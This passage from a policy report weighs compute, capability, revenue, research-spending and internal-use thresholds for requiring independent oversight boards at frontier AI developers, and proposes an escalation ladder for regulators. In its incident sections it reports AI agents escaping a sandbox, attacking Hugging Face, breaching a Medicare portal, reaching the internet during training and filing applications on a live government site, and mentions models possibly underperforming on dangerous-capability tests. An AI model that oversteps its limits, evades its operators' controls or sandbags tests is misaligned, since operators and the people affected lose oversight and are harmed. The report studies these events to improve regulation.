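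Compute thresholds also affect few companies. Only a handful can carry out the largest training runs, and only once or twice a year, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Caputo (2025) adds that regulators can track the resources these runs need and use them to roughly predict a model's abilities.

Checking the numbers is harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing rules rely on self-reported figures that no one can independently verify. Developers can also partly choose what they count. Training runs often fail and restart, and engineers abandon some versions of a model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could hide much of their work from oversight by leaving out repeated calculations and abandoned versions. A developer could also train a small model on a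 larger one's answers, a technique called distillation, and count only the small model's training.

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two ways. The compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. At that rate it grows tenfold in about 20 months, so a threshold that only the largest models cross today would soon cover ordinary ones. Developers also find ways to build capable models with less training. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which improves its answers by spending more time on them, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model beat many leading models at mathematics and coding but was almost certainly trained with fewer than the 10^26 operations that a California bill would have set as its threshold.

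*Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing compute rules and finds that none attaches a duty to inference, the computing that a finished model does when people use it. A developer can therefore make a model more capable by letting it run for longer on each query without getting closer to the legal threshold.

Supporters of compute thresholds accept many of these problems. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls compute an "indirect" proxy and recommends letting regulators revise thresholds quickly, using capability tests as a guide. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a state working group concluded that compute should not be the only test and may work best as a cheap first filter for finding companies that deserve a closer look. That role is sensible here too, because a large training run is a good reason to examine a developer but weak grounds by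 itself for deciding who sits on its board.

### Tested dangerous capabilities

Capability tests come closest to measuring the danger itself, for instance by checking whether a model can break into a well-defended network. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have policies that require stronger security and deployment controls when a model reaches a capability threshold, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes. A law could use similar thresholds to require a stronger oversight body.

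The difficulty is that the developer usually runs the tests and sets the thresholds. Outside evaluators can check the results if they get enough access. But a model may score much higher with more time or better tools, so a tester who limits these can report a reassuringly low score.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if finding a dangerous capability brings a developer under stricter rules, the developer has a reason not to look for it. They also note that dangerous capabilities may appear during training, when they are hardest to measure. A rule that waited for a clear test result would often take effect too late.

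The description of a dangerous capability can stay useful for years, because a model that can shut down a power grid will be just as dangerous in 2030. Tests for that capability go out of date much faster, as models master old tasks and developers find new ways to use them. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the federal testing centre develop a definition of frontier models that changes with their capabilities. This would avoid a fixed numerical threshold, but the centre would need far more staff and money to keep the definition current.

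### Revenue

Revenue reflects how much a company sells and what it can afford. It also roughly indicates how widely customers use its models, which compute does not measure. But a developer can have a dangerous model before it has customers, or give a popular model away.

Revenue is the easiest of the five measures to check. Listed companies publish audited accounts, and a regulator could demand them from private ones. A company could try to divide its sales among subsidiaries, but a rule can count affiliates together, as California's does. Delay is a larger problem, because California and New York both use revenue from the previous calendar year, and AI developers can grow enormously in that time.

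Anthropic's accounts show how much this matters. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* reports the company's revenue and operating losses, which add up to its operating costs.

| Period | Revenue | Operating costs | Would a $500 million test of the previous year's revenue cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $0.6 billion | No |
| 2024 | $386 million | $3.4 billion | No |
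| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $12.6 billion | No |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $17.0 billion | Yes |

Such a test would not have covered Anthropic at any point in 2025, although the company's revenue in the first six months of that year was more than twice the threshold. Its revenue reached $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, or about $500 million every four days. A higher threshold would not have fixed the delay, but a test based on the latest quarter's revenue, multiplied by four, would have covered Anthropic much sooner.

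### Research spending and the case for regulating the company

Ball, a policy analyst, and Ramakrishnan, a law professor, argue for entity-based regulation, in which laws on frontier AI cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Their sample wording covers companies that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plan to in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and lawmakers could count spending on compute instead.

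Part of their argument is that, in practice, legislators can follow companies and their budgets more easily than models. Under a rule about models, officials have to decide when a changed model counts as a new one, and whether to count the computing that produced its training data or the computing behind an earlier AI system that helped design it. States could answer these questions differently, so the same model might be covered in one and exempt in another.

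Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some dangers come from a developer's conduct rather than its models' properties. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal body meant to prevent such failures. A law about models could miss all three. They compare AI with banking, where products change quickly and a failure in a bank's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drug regulators can examine products one at a time because a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

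This argument is especially strong for rules on oversight bodies, because a board oversees the whole company and it makes little sense for its independence to depend on the size of one training run. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention independent safety auditors and a chief risk officer who reports to the board as possible requirements for covered companies, but do not endorse any particular set.

A spending test would also have covered Anthropic earlier. Its research spending probably passed $1 billion in 2024, when its costs were almost nine times its revenue. Because the proposed test counts planned spending, it could have applied that year, at least a year before the revenue test.

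But research spending is harder to verify than revenue. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) estimates that at least $5.9 billion of the company's $8.9 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use. Anthropic treats its computing power as one shared pool and does not disclose how it decides the split between these uses and serving customers. A developer near a spending threshold could therefore classify some research as serving customers.

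Discounts create another loophole. Amazon and Google supply Anthropic with computing power and are among its largest shareholders, according to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO*. A supplier that owned part of a smaller developer could sell it computing power at a large enough discount to keep the developer's recorded spending under $1 billion. A rule could prevent this by counting computing power at its market price.

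Developers might also split their research among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that such evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading developers. They are less confident about dangerous models from smaller companies, and admit they have no very good answer if such models become common.

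The California working group was more sceptical, judging generic thresholds for developers to be "generally undesirable given the current AI landscape". One reason for doubt is that budgets, like compute, do not measure danger. A company that spends $2 billion on harmless research would pose less danger than one that spends $200 million on a model that helps people make weapons.

Cheaper AI makes the second company more likely. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said its Opus 5.5 model, released in September 2026, cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, which would let a customer run about two-thirds more tasks for the same money. This figure covers using a model rather than training one, and part of the saving came from a lower price. But developers also use models for research, so a company that stays below a fixed spending threshold can do more each year. The threshold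 might therefore have to fall over time, whereas bank regulators usually raise theirs.

### Risk from internal use

The other measures can miss what a developer does with models it never sells, such as the unreleased one involved in the Hugging Face attack. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that uses a powerful model to trade on financial markets, in which case the danger also depends on the people and systems around the model. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for instance if one can act on its own and the other can provide instructions for making a biological weapon.

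Anthropic warns in its share-sale filing that using AI to speed up research may increase models' capabilities faster than the company can develop safeguards (quoted in Arizona Daily Star, *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*).

No single number measures this risk, but a rule could depend on what AI agents may do inside a company without a person's approval. For example, it could cover any developer whose agents can change the code that trains its next model or reach the internet during tests. These permissions would stay relevant longer than a compute threshold, since they would be risky for any sufficiently capable model. But they would also become common, because ordinary software companies let agents edit code too. The test should therefore apply only to companies that train their own general-purpose models.

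Verification is the rule's weak point because only the developer can see most internal use. A developer could comply on paper by having an engineer approve every request without reading it. A regulator would need access to logs and the right to question staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that covered developers disclose, at regular intervals, major new capabilities in any model they are training, storing or deploying. This would at least stop developers from avoiding disclosure by not releasing a model.

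### Four developers and five tests

The four developers below and their figures are invented. The compute and revenue thresholds come from California's, and the spending threshold comes from Ball and Ramakrishnan's. The open-weight developer publishes its models' weights, so anyone can download and run them.

| Test | Large listed developer | Fast-growing private developer | Laboratory with no revenue | Open-weight developer abroad |
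|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run above 10^26 operations | 5 × 10^26: caught | 8 × 10^25: missed | 2 × 10^26: caught | 6 × 10^25: missed |
| Outsiders find a dangerous cyberattack capability | Found: caught | Found: caught | No outside test: missed | Found: caught |
| Revenue above $500 million last year | $30 billion: caught | $300 million: missed | None: missed | $150 million: missed |
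| Research spending above $1 billion, past or planned | $15 billion: caught | $1.8 billion: caught | $1.2 billion: caught | $400 million: missed |
| Agents can change training code without approval | Yes: caught | Yes: caught | Yes: caught | Unknown: missed |

The listed developer meets every test, so the choice of measure matters mainly for the other three. California and New York impose their heaviest duties only on developers that cross both the compute and revenue thresholds, and only the listed developer does. The private developer might cross the revenue threshold the next year, but the laboratory could build a very dangerous model without ever selling anything.

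The spending test and the internal-use test cover the same three developers. The spending test is the better main threshold because an accountant can check it, while the internal-use test depends on what each company discloses about its own agents.

Only the capability test applies to the foreign developer. Outsiders can easily test its models because the weights are public, but by the time they do, copies have spread widely. A government could restrict the developer's business in its own market, but it would struggle to make a foreign company change its board. For a world with many such models, Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend making critical infrastructure harder to attack, which would do more good than any rule about directors.

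### Costs and protection for incumbents

Critics of scaled requirements worry that they will burden smaller companies and protect the largest. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, raised the second concern at Georgetown University in September 2026, just after Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had asked the government to let AI developers coordinate a slowdown without breaking antitrust law. Ferguson, who said he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, warned that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, similarly objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies".

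Concern about who writes the rules is justified, since the signatories of the White House Accord could choose standards that suit companies of their own size. But a high spending threshold would impose the cost of a safety committee on the largest companies and exempt most of their challengers. Even a developer just over the $1 billion threshold could pay for a committee as expensive as Meta's Oversight Board once was with only about 2% of its research budget.

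In August, Ferguson called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and said the main risks to competition were in chips, power and construction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). A shortage of qualified directors may be a more serious problem than money. If the largest developers hire most of the suitable experts, a new company could struggle to fill even three seats.

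Ferguson prefers to enforce existing law. The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). It then subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each 50-page demand covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). On 26 October, the day Anthropic began pitching its shares to investors, the FTC also demanded testimony from the company's executives. People at other AI companies received similar demands.

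Enforcement like this puts no burden on careful small companies, an advantage over a standing rule. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that Ferguson has promised to apply existing laws strictly while warning against rules that create a "moat" around large companies. But the inquiry followed a series of incidents, so it cannot replace a requirement that applies before anything goes wrong. The documents it collects could still help lawmakers learn which kinds of developers have weak oversight.

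### Staying just below the line

Any threshold gives companies near it a reason to stay below it or disguise their size. A developer that would face the whole model clause at $1 billion in research spending might report $990 million. Lawmakers could weaken this incentive by adding duties gradually. For instance, a developer that spends $100 million on research might need one independent director to receive incident reports, and one that spends $1 billion would need the full committee. These amounts are only suggestions, and a legislature would need better data on developers' costs to set them.

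Combined tests are also harder to avoid if meeting any one of them is enough to trigger the requirements. A developer trying to stay below both a spending line and a compute line would have to limit its research as well as its reported spending. But each extra test brings in some harmless companies. A cautious version would require the committee automatically when a developer crossed the spending line, while the regulator would only start a review after a large training run.

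After such a review, the regulator could designate a developer that falls below the spending threshold but poses a similar danger, as the OCC can when it applies its heightened standards to smaller banks. It could base this decision on capability tests and evidence about internal use, which are too uncertain or too easy to manipulate to serve as automatic thresholds. Designation would cover the laboratory in the example even if it cut its budget to $900 million.

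Companies would have reason to fear arbitrary or political designations. Curi reports that Anthropic had warned investors it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. A designation law should therefore require written reasons, a chance to respond and a quick appeal. Congress would also have to grant the power clearly. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, American courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, and they expect clear permission from Congress for decisions of major importance.

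Thresholds need regular revision too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that any threshold for compulsory audits must be able to change, whichever measure lawmakers choose. The European Commission can amend the EU's compute threshold without a new law, while California requires only an annual reassessment, according to the Center for Data Innovation. Yearly reviews are too slow for an industry where one company's revenue grew almost twelvefold in 2025.

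A developer that crosses the threshold should also have to comply quickly, so that it does not outgrow its rules as Silicon Valley Bank did. It could notify the regulator as soon as its budget for the coming year exceeds the threshold, and then have 90 days to form its committee. That would give it time to recruit members before it spent most of that budget.

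## What should let an authority demand more independence

A spending threshold determines how much oversight a developer starts with, but it doesn't reflect how the developer behaves afterwards. The cases suggest seven escalation triggers, events or findings that would let an authority demand more from a particular company.

| Trigger | Closest precedent | Evidence an authority would need |
|---|---|---|
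| Serious incident | FAA capped 737 MAX production after a panel blew off in flight | Logs of what the AI agents did, which controls they got past and whom they affected |
| Late or false reporting | Prosecutors charged Boeing after two of its pilots deceived the FAA | When staff knew, when they reported it and what they left out |
| Failed audit | FTC moved to tighten Meta's order after an assessor found gaps | The auditor's report and working papers |
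| Repeated findings | Several Yellow results put a nuclear plant in Column 4 | A dated list of faults and repairs |
| Managers overrule the oversight body | Boeing's unit members can report interference to the FAA | The body's written objection and the managers' reply |
| Developer declares its highest risk level | Banks report the capital figures that lead to corrective action | The declaration and the test results behind it |
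| Independent members leave | Exchanges limit how long an audit committee member who loses independence may stay | A current list of members and their ties, and any resignation letters |

An authority with little technical skill could act on a late report or a vacant seat on the oversight body, because dates and membership lists are easy to check. Serious incidents take more expertise to judge, and the law needs to define them carefully.

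California's definition of a reportable incident is too narrow for this purpose. Under SB 53, developers must tell the state only about incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The law also excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script* that New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition, and that no escape by AI agents has clearly met it so far.

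Three federal agencies published a more useful definition in October 2026, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. A "control incident" occurs when AI agents take significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator set. A "near-miss" is an event that did not go that far but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so. The attack on Hugging Face would clearly count as a control incident. But the agencies' guidance is voluntary, and a law would have to define "significant". The agencies also treat an action as instructed if an outsider tricked the agent into it, so a developer might avoid the trigger by blaming a hidden prompt. A plan that Governor Gavin Newsom presented on 18 November would extend California's own rules to losses of control, according to Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026).

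A developer's own declaration that its model is dangerous needs different treatment, because responsible companies should make such declarations. If they were punished for it, companies would test less or declare late. A declaration should therefore lead to extra help for the oversight body, while a developer that hides a dangerous result should face a much harsher consequence.

### Responsive regulation

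*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, sets out the best-known theory of escalation. It arranges a regulator's responses in a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, followed by warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of a company's licence and, at the tip, permanent loss of the licence. The regulator normally starts at the base, moves up if the company does not cooperate, and comes back down when the company reforms.

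Their reasoning draws on game theory. Persuasion takes few resources and keeps the goodwill of companies that want to comply, but it works on the others only if they believe the regulator will go further. A regulator with a single drastic sanction has trouble making that threat credible, as the FAA did with its power to withdraw Boeing's whole authorisation. Intermediate steps solve this problem because the regulator can realistically use them.

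Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed "enforced self-regulation", in which a company writes its own safety rules, a regulator approves them, and an internal compliance group checks that staff follow them. If managers overrule the group, its director must tell the regulator. This is close to the fifth trigger in the table, and it would suit AI developers because they already write their own safety frameworks. Its weakness is that managers who can talk the group out of objecting rarely need to overrule it formally.

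Critics have raised several problems with the pyramid. Robert Baldwin and Julia Black, in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008), argue that climbing it step by step does not suit potentially catastrophic risks, where a regulator may have to start near the top. Karen Yeung, a legal scholar, worries that it can be unfair, because two companies that commit the same breach can receive different penalties if one was more cooperative. *The "Compliance" Trap* (2006), Christine Parker's study of Australia's competition regulator, found that tough enforcement is hard to sustain when politicians and business do not regard the offence as a serious wrong.

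Baldwin and Black's objection matters most for AI, and to address it, a rule should let the authority skip steps when danger is continuing. Publishing the entry conditions for each step would partly answer Yeung's objection. Parker's is harder to answer because a law cannot create the political support that an authority needs to use its strongest powers.

### A ladder for AI developers

The ladder below applies these ideas to a developer that already has the three-member safety committee from the model clause. Its deadlines and numbers are proposals.

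| Step | What the authority requires | Entry | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Explanation | The committee explains the event in writing within ten days; any test or training run involved stays stopped for up to 30 days | Any of the seven triggers | The authority accepts the explanation |
| 2. Added members | Two more independent members, whom the authority approves in advance | A late report, a seat empty for 90 days, or managers overruling the committee | A year without another trigger |
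| 3. Dedicated staff | A minimum number of full-time staff who report only to the committee and can read logs directly | A failed audit, a declared highest risk level, or an incident whose warning signs never reached the committee | Two audits in a row find that the staff get the records they ask for |
| 4. Outside monitor | A monitor whom the authority chooses and the developer pays | A false report, withheld information, a third finding of the same fault, or a second incident within a year that reaches outsiders' systems | The monitor confirms that the repairs have worked for a year |
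| 5. Limits | No release of the model concerned, or no training or tests of a specified kind | Danger that is continuing, or failure to meet the terms of step 4 | An outside test shows that the fault is gone |

The model clause lets the committee hire staff, but a committee that trusts the managers might hire very few, so step 3 takes that choice away. Under step 4, the authority chooses the monitor, because Boeing chose its own consultant after breaking its agreement with prosecutors.

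A developer can enter at any step. If agents were still attacking another company, the authority could go straight to step 5. Limits at that step should lapse after 90 days unless the authority renews them with written reasons, since a developer could lose its position in the market because of a forgotten restriction. To leave a step, a developer also needs evidence that its repairs work. At Wells Fargo, new directors and written plans alone did not make the board demanding.

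### Testing the ladder on OpenAI

Suppose an authority had been able to use this ladder since May 2026, and that developers had to report control incidents and near-misses within 72 hours.

| Date | Event at OpenAI | Trigger and step | What the authority would have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Staff notice messages between agents that should be isolated | None | Nothing, because staff did not understand the messages |
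| 27 June | Responders trace suspicious activity to an evaluation and let it continue | Incident: step 1 | A report by 30 June, if staff thought the activity reportable |
| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server; tests resume on 7 July | Incident: step 1 | A report by 7 July, on the same condition |
| July | Agents attack Hugging Face | Incident: step 1, or step 3 if the SSC had not heard the warnings | Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July; OpenAI's role days later |
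| Early September | OpenAI classes its Astra model as critical | Declared highest risk level: step 3 | The public declaration |
| September | Australia has learned that an agent breached its Medicare statistics portal | Late report and second outside breach: step 4 | OpenAI's message, a month after it discovered the breach |
| September | A model in training reaches the internet | Incident: step 1 | A report within 72 hours |
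| November | California alleges that OpenAI withheld details of incidents | Withheld information: step 4 | OpenAI's answers to the authority's own questions |

The ladder would have helped most at the end of June, when a report of the suspicious activity would have stopped the evaluation for up to 30 days, a period that includes the attack on Hugging Face. But the responders had already decided they didn't need to stop, so they might also have decided there was nothing to report. Including near-misses among the events to report makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out.

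Better monitoring would help staff recognise an incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July through its newer monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI ran the replay itself and knew what to look for, so the result may overstate how well the system works. In the September training incident, though, the system flagged the model's internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. A developer with detection that fast would have little excuse for missing a 72-hour deadline.

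The Medicare case is a clearer example of late reporting. OpenAI sent its warning to a general public inbox. Fischer and Presta recount that it later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Many companies would think it careful to wait for the full facts, so a rule should require a short early report and let the company correct it later.

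Under this ladder, an authority would have ordered an outside monitor for OpenAI in September. In reality, Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), and California sued in mid-November. A monitor could have asked for the full list of incidents that California says it never received. However, choosing a monitor would have taken time, and OpenAI might have appealed.

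The events do not test every trigger. There is no public record of an outside compliance audit that OpenAI could have failed, and Zico Kolter testified that nobody had pushed back against the SSC's decisions. The committee gained an expert in September, when Paul Christiano joined. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency, left the company and argued that it fixes safety problems only after they emerge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. He was not on the committee, so his exit would not have been a trigger, but an authority could have interviewed him.

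The test is also easy to pass, because the ladder was designed with what happened in mind. The next failure might be a stolen model or a sabotaged safety test, and its early signs could look quite different.

### Automatic and discretionary triggers

Automatic triggers are fast and hard to lobby against, but they work only if they measure the right thing. At Silicon Valley Bank, prompt corrective action never began because its triggers tracked capital. Examiners, who could use their judgment, saw many of the problems but acted too slowly.

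For AI developers, a trigger could bring steps 1 to 3 into effect automatically, since they impose relatively little burden and mainly strengthen the committee. The authority should decide on steps 4 and 5 case by case, because a monitor or a halt to training can do real damage if the authority has the facts wrong. To keep it from putting off decisions, it should have to act within 30 days of a trigger or publish its reasons for not acting.

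Even the less demanding steps could become a burden. The 80 or more losses of control that OpenAI reported to California would each have required an explanation and a stopped test, taking up a lot of the safety team's time. The authority could accept one explanation for several incidents with the same cause, which would also help it see which causes recurred.

### Incidents that companies hide

Any rule that tightens independence requirements after incidents gives companies a reason to keep quiet about them, and disclosure is already slow. Manifold Security, which sells security products for AI, counted 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. The median time from the first such action to disclosure was 70 days, and only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the cause, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure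 etiquette look like?*. The count leaves out undisclosed incidents. Some incidents became public only after independent researchers found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

One remedy is to treat prompt reports leniently. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website between May and August 2026, after the practice version of the form failed to load. Anthropic itself reported this to the government. Jay Clayton, who heads the federal Super Intelligence Force, said the company was told to help those affected and prevent a repeat, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. Those instructions are roughly what step 1 would require.

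The Force has also considered limiting legal liability, but accounts of its 12 November meeting differ on who would benefit. Shorouk News' *US Recommendation for AI Companies to Report Cybersecurity Incidents*, relaying a Bloomberg story, reports that officials wanted agencies to limit liability for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious incidents. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies after AI-driven attacks had overwhelmed their defences.

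Relief for victims seems easy to justify. For AI developers, a law could waive fines for an incident reported on time but keep the ladder's requirements, because a company that reports honestly may still need better oversight. A developer that conceals an incident should go directly to step 4. Developers would then have more to fear from hiding an incident than from reporting it, provided that employees and outside victims could also report incidents to the authority.

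### Appeals, politics and technical staff

Meta has spent three and a half years disputing whether the FTC may tighten its privacy order. A statute could prevent much of this kind of dispute by stating who may move a developer to a higher step and on what grounds. Steps 1 to 4 should stay in force during an appeal, as an NRC finding does until the agency changes the grade. For step 5, a developer should get a hearing before a judge within about two weeks, because a wrongful halt could do harm that a court couldn't later undo.

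A power to stop training would also tempt politicians to punish a company that criticised them or spare a friendly one. Both risks are plausible in the United States. The White House asked staff at the federal testing centre for informal reports, although PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) points out that the centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. Lau and colleagues report that in November Donald Trump personally lobbied the board of Nvidia, which signed the White House Accord, before the board reinstated the company's chief executive. A bipartisan commission with fixed terms would protect a developer better than an official whom the president can dismiss. Publishing the reasons for each decision would make favouritism easier to spot.

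A lack of expertise may be less of an obstacle for an authority than it seems. Thallam (2026) argues in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* that recent testing failures came from faulty test environments, which years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented. If so, an authority could begin with experienced security inspectors, who are much easier to find than people who can judge whether a model is aligned. The inspectors would be less useful for deciding whether a model had deliberately underperformed on a dangerous-capability test.

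### Who could hold the power

Researchers have proposed supervisory authorities for frontier AI developers for several years. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) describes an authority that could demand information, investigate on site, require audits, publicly name companies that break the rules and exclude them from the market. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) recommends starting with broad safety principles and close supervision, possibly with regulators permanently based in developers' offices. That arrangement resembles the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's use of resident inspectors and would suit step 4 well.

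Others would leave more to private organisations. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that prosecuting crimes after they happen gives developers too little duty to prevent harm, but would give private bodies much of the supervision. According to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, Clayton may allow the industry to set up its own body for safety and security standards. An industry body could pay enough to attract experts, but it would be a poor choice for deciding whether one of its own members needed a monitor, unless a public authority could overrule it.

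No existing US federal body has all of these powers. Clayton calls the Force "the cop on the beat", but no statute gives it authority, and its task is to send recommendations to the president within 120 days. The FTC can investigate and negotiate consent orders, so it could secure steps 2 to 4 in a settlement with one company, though it would first need a violation of consumer law. The testing centre has some of the technical knowledge but no enforcement powers. Congress could create a commission that developers fund through fees, as nuclear operators fund inspections.

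States may act sooner than Congress, according to Lau and colleagues, who report that Democrats won attorney general offices in five more states in November. California's attorney general already has an agreement with OpenAI and could seek terms similar to the ladder's in a settlement. New York's new office for AI developers will belong to the Department of Financial Services, which required an outside monitor at the bank Standard Chartered in 2012. If several states act, a developer could face several monitors with different instructions, so the states would do better to share one.

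The European Commission currently has the strongest powers, and its AI Office is already using some of them. Fischer and Presta explain that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack, because the AI Act's definition of a serious incident arguably does not cover it, and the Commission's guidance that cybersecurity breaches count is not binding. The Commission could also improve oversight through Article 93 of the Act, which lets it make a provider's commitments binding when the provider offers them to reduce a systemic risk. A provider could offer more independent members on its oversight body or an outside monitor, much as a company does in an American consent order.

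The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute has technical staff who test leading models by agreement with developers, but it lacks the legal powers that British financial regulators have. Those regulators approve the chairs of large banks' risk and audit committees before they start. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, they can also order a review of a firm by an outside expert, at the firm's expense. Parliament could give a regulator similar powers over AI developers and let the institute advise on whom to approve and what to review.
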